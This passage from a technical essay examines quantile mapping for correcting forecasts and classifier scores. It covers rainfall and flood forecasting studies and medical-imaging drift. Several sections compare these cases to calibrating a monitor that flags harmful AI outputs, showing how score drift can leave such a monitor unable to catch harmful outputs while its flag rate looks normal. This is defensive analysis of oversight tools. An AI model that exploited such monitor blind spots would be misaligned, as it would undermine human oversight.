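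The Sahel, the dry northern part of the region, is at the other extreme. The raw U-Net had a CSI of 0.073 there for rain above 20 mm, so one more hit could come with 13 more false alarms and still raise the index. The Sahel also improved the most from mapping on the fractions skill score, which compares the predicted and observed shares of heavy rain within small neighbourhoods, here five cells by five, and so gives some credit for a near miss. The score rose from 0.189 to 0.289 in the Sahel, which is still low, and from 0.501 to 0.515 over the whole region. A model that almost never predicts heavy rain scores close to zero on this measure, so a very dry model can gain a lot just by predicting heavy rain more often.

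A forecaster maximizes CSI by warning whenever the chance of an event exceeds CSI / (1 + CSI). At a CSI of 0.186, that threshold is about 16%, so the least certain warnings would be wrong more than five times in six. That may be reasonable for floods, where a miss can lead to deaths, but CSI doesn't measure the harm from a miss or a false alarm.

The break-even point is even higher for rarer events. The monitor in the first section, which caught 70 of 100 harmful outputs, had a CSI of 0.0637. Lowering its threshold raised the CSI to 0.0644. An operator who relied on CSI would call this an improvement, even though reviewers had to read 14 more harmless outputs for each additional harmful one the monitor caught.

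### Drier models gain more

Sagna and colleagues mapped six sets of predictions. The next table lists them from driest to wettest, based on the ratio of predicted to observed 99th-percentile rainfall. DeepESD is a simpler neural network that works from coarser inputs. The generative network produces an ensemble of realistic-looking rain fields, and the table gives scores for only one of them.

| Prediction | 99th percentile before mapping, relative to observed | CSI at 40 mm | Correlation | Root-mean-square error (mm a day) |
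|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepESD | 0.67 | 0.143 → 0.184 | 0.581 → 0.554 | 8.88 → 10.10 |
| U-Net | 0.71 | 0.162 → 0.186 | 0.613 → 0.578 | 8.61 → 9.96 |
| U-Net with ERA5 rainfall as an input | 0.76 | 0.180 → 0.192 | 0.621 → 0.587 | 8.58 → 9.83 |
| ERA5 rainfall | 0.85 | 0.125 → 0.139 | 0.465 → 0.480 | 10.71 → 10.83 |
| Generative network, one member | 1.02 | 0.115 → 0.119 | 0.421 → 0.440 | 11.71 → 11.24 |
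| ERA5 with spatial disaggregation | 1.05 | 0.141 → 0.140 | 0.477 → 0.480 | 11.18 → 10.88 |

Mapping raised CSI most for the driest model and not at all for the last one, which already included a quantile mapping. DeepESD's CSI was well below the U-Net's before mapping and almost equal to it afterwards, so much of the original gap came from how often each model predicted heavy rain. Comparing two detectors at the same raw threshold could be misleading for the same reason.

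Mapping raised the root-mean-square error by more than a millimetre for the three dry networks and lowered the correlation by about 0.03. It stretches predictions that are only partly right about when and where it rains, so a misplaced storm becomes a bigger error. Selecting for the lowest error would therefore have meant not mapping. The researchers instead chose among mapping designs by looking for good event scores and a realistic distribution.

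The other three predictions are exceptions, as their correlation rose slightly. The mapping uses a separate map for each cell and calendar month instead of a single increasing map, so it can also correct regional errors. Raw ERA5 is too wet along the Guinean coast and too dry inland, and separate maps can reduce rainfall on the coast and increase it inland. Giving each product its own map had the same effect in the previous section.

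For the U-Net, the separate maps seem to have added little information. The day-to-day correlation between predicted and observed rain within a cell averaged 0.46 both before and after mapping. Sagna and colleagues did not compare the mapped U-Net with the raw one at a lower threshold, which would have shown how many of the 15 extra hits depended on mapping.

### Models that predict too many events

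If mapping lowers the predictions around the threshold, neither hits nor false alarms can increase. The false alarm ratio usually falls, because the warnings that disappear only just reached the threshold, and these are wrong more often than those well above it. For example, reversing the change in the West African figures would cut warnings from 125 to 43, with 67 fewer false alarms and 15 fewer hits.

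Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a global ensemble flood prediction system in Peru*, measured the loss of hits. They tested the Global Flood Awareness System, whose forecasts aid organisations use to send help before a flood arrives. In Peru, its raw forecasts of river flow were too high almost everywhere. They took 19 floods from disaster databases and counted each one once for every region it affected, which gave 61 events. A region received a warning if three forecasts in a row gave at least a tenth of its river cells more than a 50% chance of exceeding a high-flow threshold.

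Mapping reduced the share of floods with a correct warning from 82% to 65%, or about ten fewer floods. Bischiniotis and colleagues expected false alarms to fall as well but did not count them, because the databases leave out floods that caused no reported damage, so a warning without a recorded flood might still have been right. In their one example, from a week before a flood in the northern region of Loreto, the raw forecasts indicated flooding in most of the country. The mapped forecasts still indicated flooding in Loreto but gave far fewer warnings in the south, where nobody reported a flood.

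The target of this mapping was the same model's simulation of each day's flow, without the errors of a weather forecast made days ahead, rather than observed river flow. That simulation caught 62% of the floods, so mapping brought the forecasts' detection rate close to 62%. The raw forecasts had caught more floods than the simulation only because they gave so many warnings. An operator who maps a monitor's new scores onto its old ones is similarly using a model's output as the target.

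In a second test, at ten river gauges, mapping changed no hits. The researchers defined high flow separately for the simulated and observed series, as anything above that series' own 90th percentile. The threshold for the simulated flows therefore moved with the mapped values, and the detection rate stayed at 0.46, as expected for an increasing map. Mapping did make the simulated flows much more accurate in cubic metres per second. Their average Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean flow, rose from −1.23 to 0.39.

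In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied quantile mapping to the Warn-on-Forecast System, an American weather model for severe storms in the next few hours. This model also overpredicts, producing strong radar echoes too often. The researchers used 200 forecasts from 2024 to fit a separate map from predicted to observed echoes for each lead time, then applied the maps to 929 forecasts from 2025. The corrected forecasts contained fewer strong echoes and came closer to the observed distribution.

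The study scored hits and false alarms only after mapping the forecasts. Half an hour ahead, the mapped forecasts caught 47% of echoes of at least 40 dBZ, which corresponds to moderate or heavy rain, and 45% of their warnings were false alarms. The raw forecasts would probably have caught more echoes and raised more false alarms, but the study gives no figures for them. In the study's main comparison, a new AI model, StormScope, caught 75% of the same echoes. Some of that gap may come from the mapping, although StormScope also had fewer false alarms.

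Those two figures also imply that the mapped system predicted about 15% fewer events than occurred (0.47 / 0.55 = 0.85), even though the mapping was meant to match the frequencies. The mapping adjusted single grid points, but the scores were based on whether a strong echo occurred anywhere in a square 33 km wide. Pathak and colleagues note that the system tends to merge several storms into one, and the same number of strong points touches fewer squares when they are in one storm than when they are spread over several. Quantile mapping can therefore produce the wrong number of warnings when they are counted over a different unit from the one that was mapped.

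### How general is the pattern?

| Study and event | Events predicted before mapping | Detection rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagna and colleagues, U-Net, rain above 40 mm | Too few | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.53 → 0.72 |
| Sagna and colleagues, U-Net, rain above 20 mm | Too few | 0.34 → 0.44 | 0.49 → 0.58 |
| Sagna and colleagues, ERA5 with spatial disaggregation, rain above 20 mm | Too few | 0.26 → 0.37 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
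| Bischiniotis and colleagues, reported floods | Too many | 0.82 → 0.65 | Not counted |
| Bischiniotis and colleagues, highest tenth of flows at gauges | Same number by definition | 0.46 → 0.46 | Unchanged |
| Pathak and colleagues, echoes of at least 40 dBZ | Too many | 0.47 after mapping | 0.45 after mapping |

When a map moves all predictions near the threshold the same way, the direction of the change in hits is certain, but the size of that change and the effect on false alarms have to be measured. Only the West African study reports both hits and false alarms, and all three of its rows come from the same region and the same four seasons. No study in the table measured how many false alarms mapping removes from a model that predicts too many events.

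One forecast can also err in both directions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of TIGGE Daily Accumulated Precipitation Forecasts over the Qu River Basin*, studied three global forecasting systems in eastern China, which tended to predict too much light rain and always predicted too little heavy rain. Quantile mapping lowers the small amounts in such a forecast and raises the large ones, so it should remove warnings at a threshold of 1 mm and add them at 20 mm. Liu and colleagues found that it improved a group of scores, including the hit rate, the false alarm ratio and CSI, more than a rival method did. But it did not make the forecast probabilities reliable, so rain forecast with a 70% chance would not necessarily fall 70% of the time.

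Many studies evaluate quantile mapping by measures other than hits and false alarms. *Enhancing GEOGLOWS River Forecast System with a High-Resolution Pre-Processing Approach* (Chancay, Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues, 2026) compared corrections for a global river model at 16,517 gauges. Quantile mapping raised the median Kling–Gupta efficiency from 0.16 to 0.48. This score combines correlation with errors in the mean and the variability, and quantile mapping corrects the last two almost by construction. The researchers suggest that less bias can mean fewer false alarms, but a better efficiency score doesn't show that false alarms fell.

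Climate simulations try to reproduce the statistics of the weather, not the weather on a particular day, so counting their hits would make little sense. But the frequency of rain still sets a minimum for the share of false alarms. *Improving the Regional Precipitation Simulation Corrected by Satellite Observation Using Quantile Mapping* (2025) corrected a model that simulates too much rain over Southeast Asia. Mapping cut its excess at the 95th percentile from 38.7% to 2.5%. Before mapping, the model simulated rain in 84.5% of cases and the satellites recorded it in 52.9%, so even if the model had simulated rain on every day the satellites recorded it, at least 37% of its rainy days would have been false alarms. After mapping, it had rain in 55.6% of cases, and the minimum fell to 5%.

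The same reasoning applies to any detector that predicts b times as many events as occur. Its detection rate can't exceed b when b is below 1, and its false alarm ratio can't be lower than 1 − 1/b when b is above 1. Matching the predicted frequency to the observed one removes both limits. How close a model then gets to a perfect score depends on whether its highest predictions fall on the real events. The raw U-Net caught 20% of heavy rain out of a possible 43%, while the mapped one caught 35% out of a possible 100%.

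Corrections that go beyond plain quantile mapping can do better. *Statistical Bias Correction of Precipitation Forecasts Based on Quantile Mapping* describes a variant that matches the forecast and observed series differently. The variant clearly improved the correlation with observed rain, while plain mapping hardly changed it. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026) used neural networks to correct rainfall forecasts for Switzerland from AIFS, the European weather centre's AI model, which often predicts light rain where none falls. The networks removed about 65% of the false alarms and kept about 90% of the correctly forecast rain.

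These networks could use the spatial pattern of rain. They removed 78% of the false rain that was more than two grid cells from any real rain, but only 44% of the false rain right beside real rain. A quantile map ignores the surrounding weather and applies the same correction to equal rainfall amounts in the same cell and month. Even the neural networks were much worse at recovering missed rain than at removing false rain, and the version that recovered more missed rain also created more new false alarms.

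## Why does the mapping not correct when and where events occur?

Quantile mapping compares how often a model predicts each amount with how often that amount occurs. It does not account for whether a prediction and an event fell on the same day. If a model forecasts a storm for the wrong day, the mapping therefore makes the amount of rain more realistic but does not change the day.

### Two lists without dates

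In this invented example, a model predicts five days of rain, and the mapping pairs the sorted predictions with the sorted observations.

| Day | Predicted (mm) | Observed (mm) | Mapped (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Thursday | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Friday | 4 | 12 | 12 |

The mapped column contains exactly the five observed amounts, but it puts the 30 mm storm on Wednesday instead of Thursday. With a warning threshold of 20 mm, both the raw and mapped forecasts miss the storm, and the mapped forecast also produces a false alarm. Mapping raises the root-mean-square error from 13.7 to 16.7 mm.

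Shuffling the observed column would not change the map, because the method sorts the columns separately before comparing them. If the 30 mm had fallen on Wednesday, the map would be the same, but the warning would be a hit.

The mapping formula uses two marginal distributions, meaning distributions of one variable on its own: one for predictions and one for observations. The number of hits depends on the joint distribution, which also describes which predictions go with which outcomes. If a forecaster warns on 1% of days and events occur on 1% of days, the detection rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

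Even with a separate map for each place and month, the order of the days within each one stays as the model had it.

### How many events a mapped forecast catches

To calculate the effect, suppose a forecast signal X and the outcome Y are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r = 0.6. An event is an outcome in the top 1%, which means Y is above 2.33.

Suppose the forecaster predicts aX for some number a. The mean squared error is

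E(Y − aX)² = 1 − 2ar + a²

The mean squared error of the prediction aX is smallest when a = r = 0.6, which gives the regression prediction 0.6X and an error of 1 − r² = 0.64. This prediction has a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 1 for the outcome. Quantile mapping stretches the prediction to match the outcome's distribution, which makes a = 1 and raises the error to 2(1 − r) = 0.80.

The regression prediction reaches 2.33 only when X exceeds 3.88, about once in 19,000 days. The mapped prediction reaches it on 1% of days. Over 100,000 days, the expected counts are:

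| | Warnings | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 5 | 3 | 997 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Mapped | 1,000 | 188 | 812 | 812 | 0.80 |

Mapping raises the detection rate from 0.3% to 19%, but 81% of the mapped forecast's warnings are false. Each extra hit comes with about 4.4 extra false alarms, close to the West African figure for rain above 40 mm. The mapped forecast still has skill, since random warnings on 1% of days would catch only 1% of events.

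The regression prediction gives so few warnings because it reaches the event level only when an event is at least 50% likely. When the mapped prediction just reaches that level, the chance of an event is 12%. A forecaster could issue the same 1,000 warnings by lowering the threshold on the regression prediction from 2.33 to 1.40.

How much mapping achieves depends on the correlation, which the mapping never measures.

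| Correlation | Events caught, regression | Events caught, mapped | Squared error, regression | Squared error, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6% | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.3% | 19% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 34% | 54% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, 46% of the mapped warnings are false. Always predicting the average would give a squared error of 1.00, and mapped forecasts have larger errors than that when the correlation is below 0.5.

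### Maraun's inflation argument

In the 1950s, weather forecasters noticed that regression predicted extremes less often than they occurred. Some multiplied the predictions by a factor that restored the observed variance, a practice called inflation. For normal distributions with equal means, this is the same as quantile mapping. In the example above, the factor is 1/0.6, or 1.67.

The regression prediction varies less than the outcome because the forecast signal explains only part of the outcome's variation. Inflation adds the missing variance by exaggerating the explained part. In *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, Maraun (2013) argued that climate researchers were repeating this mistake when they mapped coarse model output onto individual rain gauges.

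Maraun chose a 25 km wide cell in the Harz Mountains in Germany from a regional climate model. Twenty rain gauges inside the cell had long enough records. For each gauge, Maraun mapped the cell's simulated daily rainfall onto the gauge's own record, separately for winter and summer. By construction, each corrected series had the same distribution as its gauge's record.

The twenty corrected series were unrealistic when taken together. Real storms often soak one valley and leave the next one dry, but each day's corrected values all came from the same simulated number, so heavy rain arrived at every gauge at once. The ranking of the gauges also became nearly fixed. The hill gauge at Stiege is wetter on average than the valley gauge at Thale. Thale still gets more rain on some real days, but it never did in the corrected data. When Maraun averaged the gauges, the area average had too many dry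 days, and its extremes were about 30% too high.

A rough calculation gives an error of similar size. Suppose the twenty gauges have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The standard deviation of their average is √((1 + 19 × 0.6)/20) = 0.79 times that of a single gauge. After mapping, all the gauges move together and the ratio is 1, so the standard deviation of the average is 27% too large. A river model given these data would simulate floods that are too large, especially in small catchments that respond quickly to rain.

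The argument applies only when the observations have a finer resolution than the model and contain local variation that the model cannot represent. Maraun considered quantile mapping feasible when the two resolutions are about the same, because the mapping then has only model errors to correct. The problem is smaller for temperature than for rainfall, because temperature varies more smoothly and its local differences mostly follow altitude. Someone who needs the total rainfall over a large catchment can avoid the problem by correcting that total directly instead of correcting the readings from twenty gauges and adding them up.

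The mapping doesn't correct timing even when the resolutions are equal. The calculation with two normal distributions doesn't involve resolution, and stretching the regression prediction increases its error whenever the correlation is below 1.

### Should forecasters use it?

Bürger defended inflation in a published comment and criticised the alternative of adding random noise. In *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"* (2014), Maraun answered that inflation suits neither prediction nor simulation. A prediction should give the expected outcome and its uncertainty, while a simulation should produce a series that behaves like real weather, which requires random variation that the forecast signal doesn't determine.

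To test prediction, Maraun simulated 100,000 cases at each of three correlations and defined an event as an outcome in the top 5%. Maraun measured performance with the Brier skill score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for an event, 0 otherwise). A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the forecasts are no better than always stating the long-run frequency.

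| Correlation | Regression, as a yes-or-no forecast | Inflated regression, as a yes-or-no forecast | Regression, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Inflation did worse every time, and Maraun called its higher hit rate a mere "hedging effect". That verdict depends partly on the score. For yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score counts errors, so a false alarm counts as much as a miss. In the earlier example with events in the top 1%, the mapped forecast makes 1,624 errors and the regression forecast makes 999. Never issuing a warning would produce 1,000, so by this score the regression forecast is barely better than no warnings and the mapped forecast is much worse.

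An operator who accepts several false alarms to avoid one miss has good reason to issue more warnings than the regression prediction would trigger. With a probability forecast, as in the last column, the operator can choose the number of warnings based on how harmful a miss would be, while quantile mapping fixes it at the number of events.

In *How Suitable is Quantile Mapping For Postprocessing GCM Precipitation Forecasts?*, Zhao and colleagues (2017) tested quantile mapping on seasonal rainfall forecasts from POAMA, an Australian climate model. They required a correction to remove bias, to make the spread of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points) reflect the real uncertainty, and to make forecasts at least as good as the long-run climate record, a property they call coherence.

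Quantile mapping removed the bias very effectively but could not guarantee the other two properties. When the raw forecasts had no significant positive correlation with the observations, the mapped forecasts tended to be worse than the climate record. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to mapping ignoring the correlation. In the normal example, regression shrinks every prediction to the average as r falls to zero, but mapping still predicts extremes at full size. They recommend methods that learn from paired forecasts and outcomes, and show that one of them, Bayesian joint probability modelling, achieves all three properties.

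Researchers who favour quantile mapping usually want a realistic distribution of events, not the correct time and place of each one. In their review of corrections for climate simulations, Lehner and colleagues conclude that methods that adjust the whole distribution usually beat those that adjust only the mean. There are no observations of the 2080s to pair with a simulation, so a regression can't be fitted, but the mapping can still produce a plausible number of hot days and heavy storms if the model's weather patterns are realistic. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' result, because forecasts for next season can be compared with what happens.

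### Wet days

Many days have exactly zero rain, and the mapping handles them differently depending on whether the model has too many or too few wet days.

Climate models usually simulate too many wet days because they produce frequent drizzle. Suppose it rains on 50% of simulated days but only 40% of real ones. A simulated day at the 55th percentile has light rain, but the observed value at that percentile is zero, so the mapping makes the day dry. It does the same to all the wet days with the lightest rain, which make up a tenth of all simulated days, and this corrects the number of wet days. But it makes the right days dry only if the model's lightest rain usually falls on days that were dry in reality.

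*Comparison of occurrence-bias-adjusting methods for hydrological impact modelling* (Van de Velde, De Baets and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate step that does the same thing before the mapping. For each calendar month, the method counts the surplus wet days in the simulation and sets that many of the lightest wet days to zero. Days with up to 0.1 mm count as dry, to allow for measurement error.

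The opposite case, where the simulation has too few rainy days, is harder. Suppose it rains on 30% of simulated days and 40% of real ones. The 70% of simulated days that are dry all have the same value, zero, so a function can't turn only some of them into rainy days. Taken literally, the formula would make every dry day wet, because the observed value at the 70th percentile is above zero. Many versions instead multiply the simulated amounts by a correction factor, so dry days stay dry.

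Lehner and colleagues tested this with an artificially dry model of Austria that had 69.9 too few wet days a year. Quantile mapping corrected the amounts on days that were already wet, but the shortage remained 69.9 days.

*Bias correction of precipitation through Singularity Stochastic Removal* (Vrac, Noël and Vautard, 2016) studied a remedy that breaks the tie by replacing each zero with a tiny random amount. It then applies the mapping and sets everything still below the trace level back to zero. Some formerly dry days now rank high enough to become wet. Lehner and colleagues added this step to a method closely related to quantile mapping and cut the shortage to about five days a year.

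Choosing dry days at random and changing them to wet corrects the number of wet days but does little to correct their dates. Suppose 400 of 1,000 days are wet, and the model predicts 300 wet days, 240 of them correctly. Of the 700 days it predicts to be dry, 160 are wet. If the correction changes 100 of those 700 to wet at random, about 23 of the changes will be right and about 77 wrong. The detection rate rises from 60% to 66%, but the false alarm ratio also rises, from 20% to 34%.

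A rule can replace the random draw in deciding how many days should be wet. Byun and Hamlet (2024), in *An improved empirical quantile mapping approach for bias correction of extreme values*, adjust the wet-day frequency by preserving the past ratio between observed and simulated frequencies. Choosing which days are wet requires other information, such as humidity or air pressure.

The order of wet and dry days also matters to rivers, because rain on wet soil runs off faster. Let w be the chance that a wet day follows a wet day, and d the chance that a dry day follows a dry day. The long-run share of wet days is

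(1 − d) / ((1 − w) + (1 − d))

Many pairs of w and d give the same share of wet days, so matching that share doesn't determine how long wet spells last. With w = 0.30 and d = 0.70, it rains on 30% of days and the average wet spell lasts 1.4 days. With w = 0.65 and d = 0.85, it also rains on 30% of days, but the average wet spell lasts 2.9 days.

*Bias in dynamically downscaled rainfall characteristics for hydroclimatic projections* (Potter, Chiew and colleagues, 2020) reports such an error in Victoria, Australia. After quantile mapping, the simulated wet days were more scattered than the real ones, and river models that used the data produced too little runoff. Potter and colleagues conclude that no version of quantile mapping can repair this. They also cite two earlier studies that found the spell lengths reasonable after correction. Quantile mapping largely keeps the climate model's sequence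 of wet and dry days, so the results can be good if the model's spells are already realistic.

### Adding noise or reordering the days

Stochastic corrections supply the local variation that Maraun found missing. *Stochastic Model Output Statistics for Bias Correcting and Downscaling Precipitation Including Extremes* (Wong, Maraun, Vrac and colleagues, 2014) develops one for rain gauges, whose records contain random small-scale variation that area averages lack. *A combined statistical bias correction and stochastic downscaling method for precipitation* (Volosciuk, Maraun and Vrac, 2017) combines model bias correction with random downscaling to local rainfall.

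In the normal example, a stochastic correction would replace X with

0.6X + 0.8ε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The result has the right variance and the right correlation with the forecast signal, so it makes a realistic simulation. It is a worse basis for warnings. Its correlation with the actual outcome is only 0.6² = 0.36, and if the forecaster warned whenever one such series exceeded 2.33, the warnings would catch about 7% of events instead of 19%. Averaging over many random series would turn them back into a probability forecast and restore the original order of the days.

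Multivariate corrections adjust the relations between variables as well as each variable's distribution. Someone modelling soil moisture, for example, may need rain, temperature and evaporation to vary together realistically. The method that Van de Velde and colleagues tested corrects each variable separately and then reorders the values by rank. This can make the combinations of values more realistic, but the reordering isn't designed to put a storm on the day it happened.

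More elaborate corrections can also do harm. Van de Velde and colleagues compared eight combinations of methods on rainfall at Uccle, near Brussels, fitting them on 1970–1989 and testing them on 1998–2017. Methods that changed the wet days at random did worse, and combining them with a multivariate correction made the results even worse. Van de Velde and colleagues recommend simpler methods for now. Models of Belgium's climate generally have too many wet days, so the result is less informative about places where the model has too few.

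### Harmful outputs that rank too low

Mapping a monitor's scores has the same limitation. In the ten-score example from the first section, suppose only the output that scored 0.15 is harmful. Mapping raises its score to 0.24, which is still below the 0.60 threshold. With any increasing map, a threshold low enough to flag this output would also flag the four harmless outputs that scored higher.

The score distribution can look normal even if an update has left a monitor's scores unrelated to harm. In that case, after a perfect mapping, the monitor in the first section would again flag 1,069 of 100,000 outputs, but it would catch about one of the 100 harmful ones instead of 70.

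Tied scores cause the dry-day problem. If a monitor gives most outputs a score of exactly zero, an operator who needs to flag more outputs than have non-zero scores has to choose among the zeros. Choosing at random restores the flag rate, but if 0.1% of the tied outputs are harmful, a thousand extra flags will catch about one harmful output.

Unlabelled scores don't show whether the monitor still ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones. To find out, the operator has to score some outputs already known to be harmful.

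## When does matching distributions restore a classifier's error rates?

Quantile mapping exactly restores a classifier's old detection and false-positive rates if two conditions hold. The drift must have changed the scores of harmful and harmless cases by the same increasing function, and the base rate must be unchanged. These conditions nearly held when breast screening introduced new scanners, and the mapping worked. They did not come close to holding over a year of change in network attacks, where a related mapping improved results in one test and worsened them in another.

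### Conditions for exact recovery

Let F₁ and F₀ be the cumulative distributions of the old scores among harmful and harmless outputs, and let π be the base rate. The reference distribution mixes the two:

F_ref(s) = πF₁(s) + (1 − π)F₀(s)

Now suppose drift turns every score s into φ(s), where φ is strictly increasing. The share of harmful outputs at or below φ(s) is still F₁(s), because φ preserves their order, and the share of harmless outputs is still F₀(s). If the base rate is also still π, then

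F_new(φ(s)) = πF₁(s) + (1 − π)F₀(s) = F_ref(s)

So φ(s) has the same rank among the new scores as s had among the old ones, and the mapping turns it back into s. For example, if an update cubes every score, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.216, and the mapping returns it to 0.60. The operator doesn't need to know that the update cubed the scores. After the mapping, the old threshold flags the same share of harmful outputs and the same share of harmless ones as it did at validation.

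Individual outputs may still change rank, as long as the score distributions of positives and negatives keep the same relation to each other. For continuous scores, this is equivalent to an unchanged ROC curve. The flag rate rises steadily along the curve, so if the base rate is also unchanged, only the old operating point has the old flag rate.

An unchanged AUC is a weaker condition and is not enough to restore the error rates. Suppose the monitor from the earlier examples, with normally distributed scores and a false-positive rate of 1%, is updated in a way that changes the spread of the harmful scores and moves their mean just enough to keep the AUC at 0.92.

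| Standard deviation of harmful scores | Mean of harmful scores | AUC | Detection rate after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 7% |
| 1 (as at validation) | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.92 | 66% |

The mapping restores a false-positive rate of about 1% in every row, but the detection rate depends on the part of the ROC curve near the threshold, which has little effect on the AUC.

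An operator can't confirm from unlabelled scores that the conditions hold, even if they know the base rate. Tasche studies this problem in credit risk, where a bank knows roughly what share of its current borrowers will default but not which ones. In an invented example with 17 credit grades, the default rate rises from 1% to 5%. Seven recalibration methods matched the 5% rate exactly or very closely, but they implied AUCs ranging from 0.80 to 0.95, all of them possible for the same borrowers.

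To choose among them, Tasche also assumes that the AUC is the same on the new data as on the old. Several of the methods assume that the new default probabilities are a strictly increasing function of the old ones. Tasche considers this a strong assumption that may hold less often than one would hope, because it requires the old model to rank the new borrowers perfectly by risk.

### Unsupervised Prediction Alignment

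The clearest success so far is the 2023 breast-screening study by Roschewitz and colleagues, who call their version of the mapping Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. They use the empirical form. They compute the score distributions of a reference set from the old scanner and an unlabelled "alignment set" from the new one, match them with a piecewise linear function, and apply that function to later scores.

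The researchers trained an ordinary image-recognition network to find cancer in mammograms. They set its threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 women screened with a Hologic scanner. They then applied the model to about 4,000 women screened with each of three other makes. In each of 500 repetitions, they fitted the map on 1,000 women without using their diagnoses and tested it on 2,500 others.

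The researchers repeated the experiment on patches of tissue from microscope slides. Half the patches were cancerous. Hospitals stain slides differently, so the colours vary. They trained the model on patches from three hospitals and tested it on patches from two others, fitting each map on 5,000 patches.

They report the results as Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

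| Test data | Youden's index before mapping | After mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner B (IMS Giotto, Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Scanner C (Siemens, UK) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Scanner D (GE, UK) | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue, fourth hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue, fifth hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

Only scanner B improved by more than sampling error. But Roschewitz and colleagues found that the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted on all five data sets, and mapping largely restored it on each.

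An alignment set of only 250 women (four images each) was enough to correct the balance, and results were stable and close to their best with 500 women for alignment and 1,000 for reference. The model flags almost a fifth of all images at this threshold, so even the smallest set, with 1,000 images, has nearly 200 above it. A monitor that flags 1% of outputs would have about ten in a sample of that size.

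Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated gradual changes, with 250 women screened each week at the start. Every week, they refitted a separate map for each scanner using the previous two weeks of scans. This kept sensitivity and specificity balanced while a new scanner replaced the old one or joined it. When they simulated a software update that sharpened the images, the balance shifted suddenly, then recovered quickly.

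### How the index rose on an unchanged ROC curve

An increasing map does not change the ROC curve, so scanner B's improvement must come from moving to a different point on that curve. Youden's index is the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal for random guessing. This distance is zero at both ends of the curve and greatest somewhere in between, so moving a badly placed threshold can raise the index without improving the model's ranking of images.

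The published tables don't list sensitivity and specificity separately, but they can be estimated because the two were nearly equal after mapping. On scanner B, each was about (1 + 0.651) / 2, or 83%. The same calculation gives about 80% for scanner C, 82% for scanner D and 93% for the tissue patches.

Before mapping, scanner B's index could have been low because the model missed too many cancers or because it flagged too many healthy images. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, suggests the second. For one new scanner, the error was 0.29 before mapping and 0.14 afterwards, compared with 0.13 on the reference scanner. Scores that were too low could have produced an error of at most about 0.02, because only about 2% of the images showed cancer, so the scores before mapping must have been far too high.

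That scanner was probably B, given the size of the shift. If so, its sensitivity before mapping was between 83% and 100%, and its false-positive rate was between 53% and 70%. A model with two normal distributions of equal variance gives a more specific estimate and shows what the opposite kind of drift would have looked like.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
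| Too low for the scores | 99% | 70% | 0.295 |
| Balanced | 83% | 17% | 0.651 |
| Too high for the scores | 30% | 0.8% | 0.295 |

On this estimate, mapping cut false alarms per 1,000 images from about 680 to 170, but it also reduced the number of cancer images flagged from 18 to 15. The higher index came entirely from fewer false alarms.

Near the balanced point, the curve is almost parallel to the diagonal, so a small move along it changes sensitivity and specificity by nearly equal and opposite amounts. In the same normal model, raising sensitivity from 83% to 90% lowers specificity from 83% to 72%, but the index drops by only 0.03. Scanners C and D could therefore regain their balance with almost no change in the index.

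Youden's index is a poor guide for monitors with strict thresholds. It gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false positives, however rare the events are. In the earlier drift example, upward drift raised the index from 0.36 to 0.59, so the mapping that restored the original rates made the monitor worse by this measure.

Roschewitz and colleagues prefer to map the scores rather than move the threshold because doctors may use the score itself, for example to decide which cases are urgent. Mapping restores the scores' old meaning, along with the old calibration error of about 0.13. Cancer was about ten times as common in the model's training images as in ordinary screening images, which probably explains why its scores were too high from the start.

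### Which changes meet the conditions?

Roschewitz and colleagues restrict the method to changes in how images are made. They assume that the AUC is the same on the new scanner and that cancer is about as common as before. If the prevalence is known to differ, an operator can resample the reference set to match it. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a score shift is unknown. They also suggest waiting a few days before applying any map so that staff can look for other causes.

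An anonymous referee in the paper's published *Peer Review File* objected that matching distributions would restore error rates in very few real situations, because scanners differ in their detectors and image processing, so a new one will usually change the ROC curve. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the AUC had stayed at about 0.89 on every mammography scanner and 0.98 on the tissue slides. They also repeated the mammography test with a threshold set for 90% specificity, and the mapping restored that specificity on all three new scanners.

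The referee also pointed out that all the images from scanner B came from Hungary and all the reference images from the UK. The study's largest correction therefore combined a new machine with a new population. The mapping still worked, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

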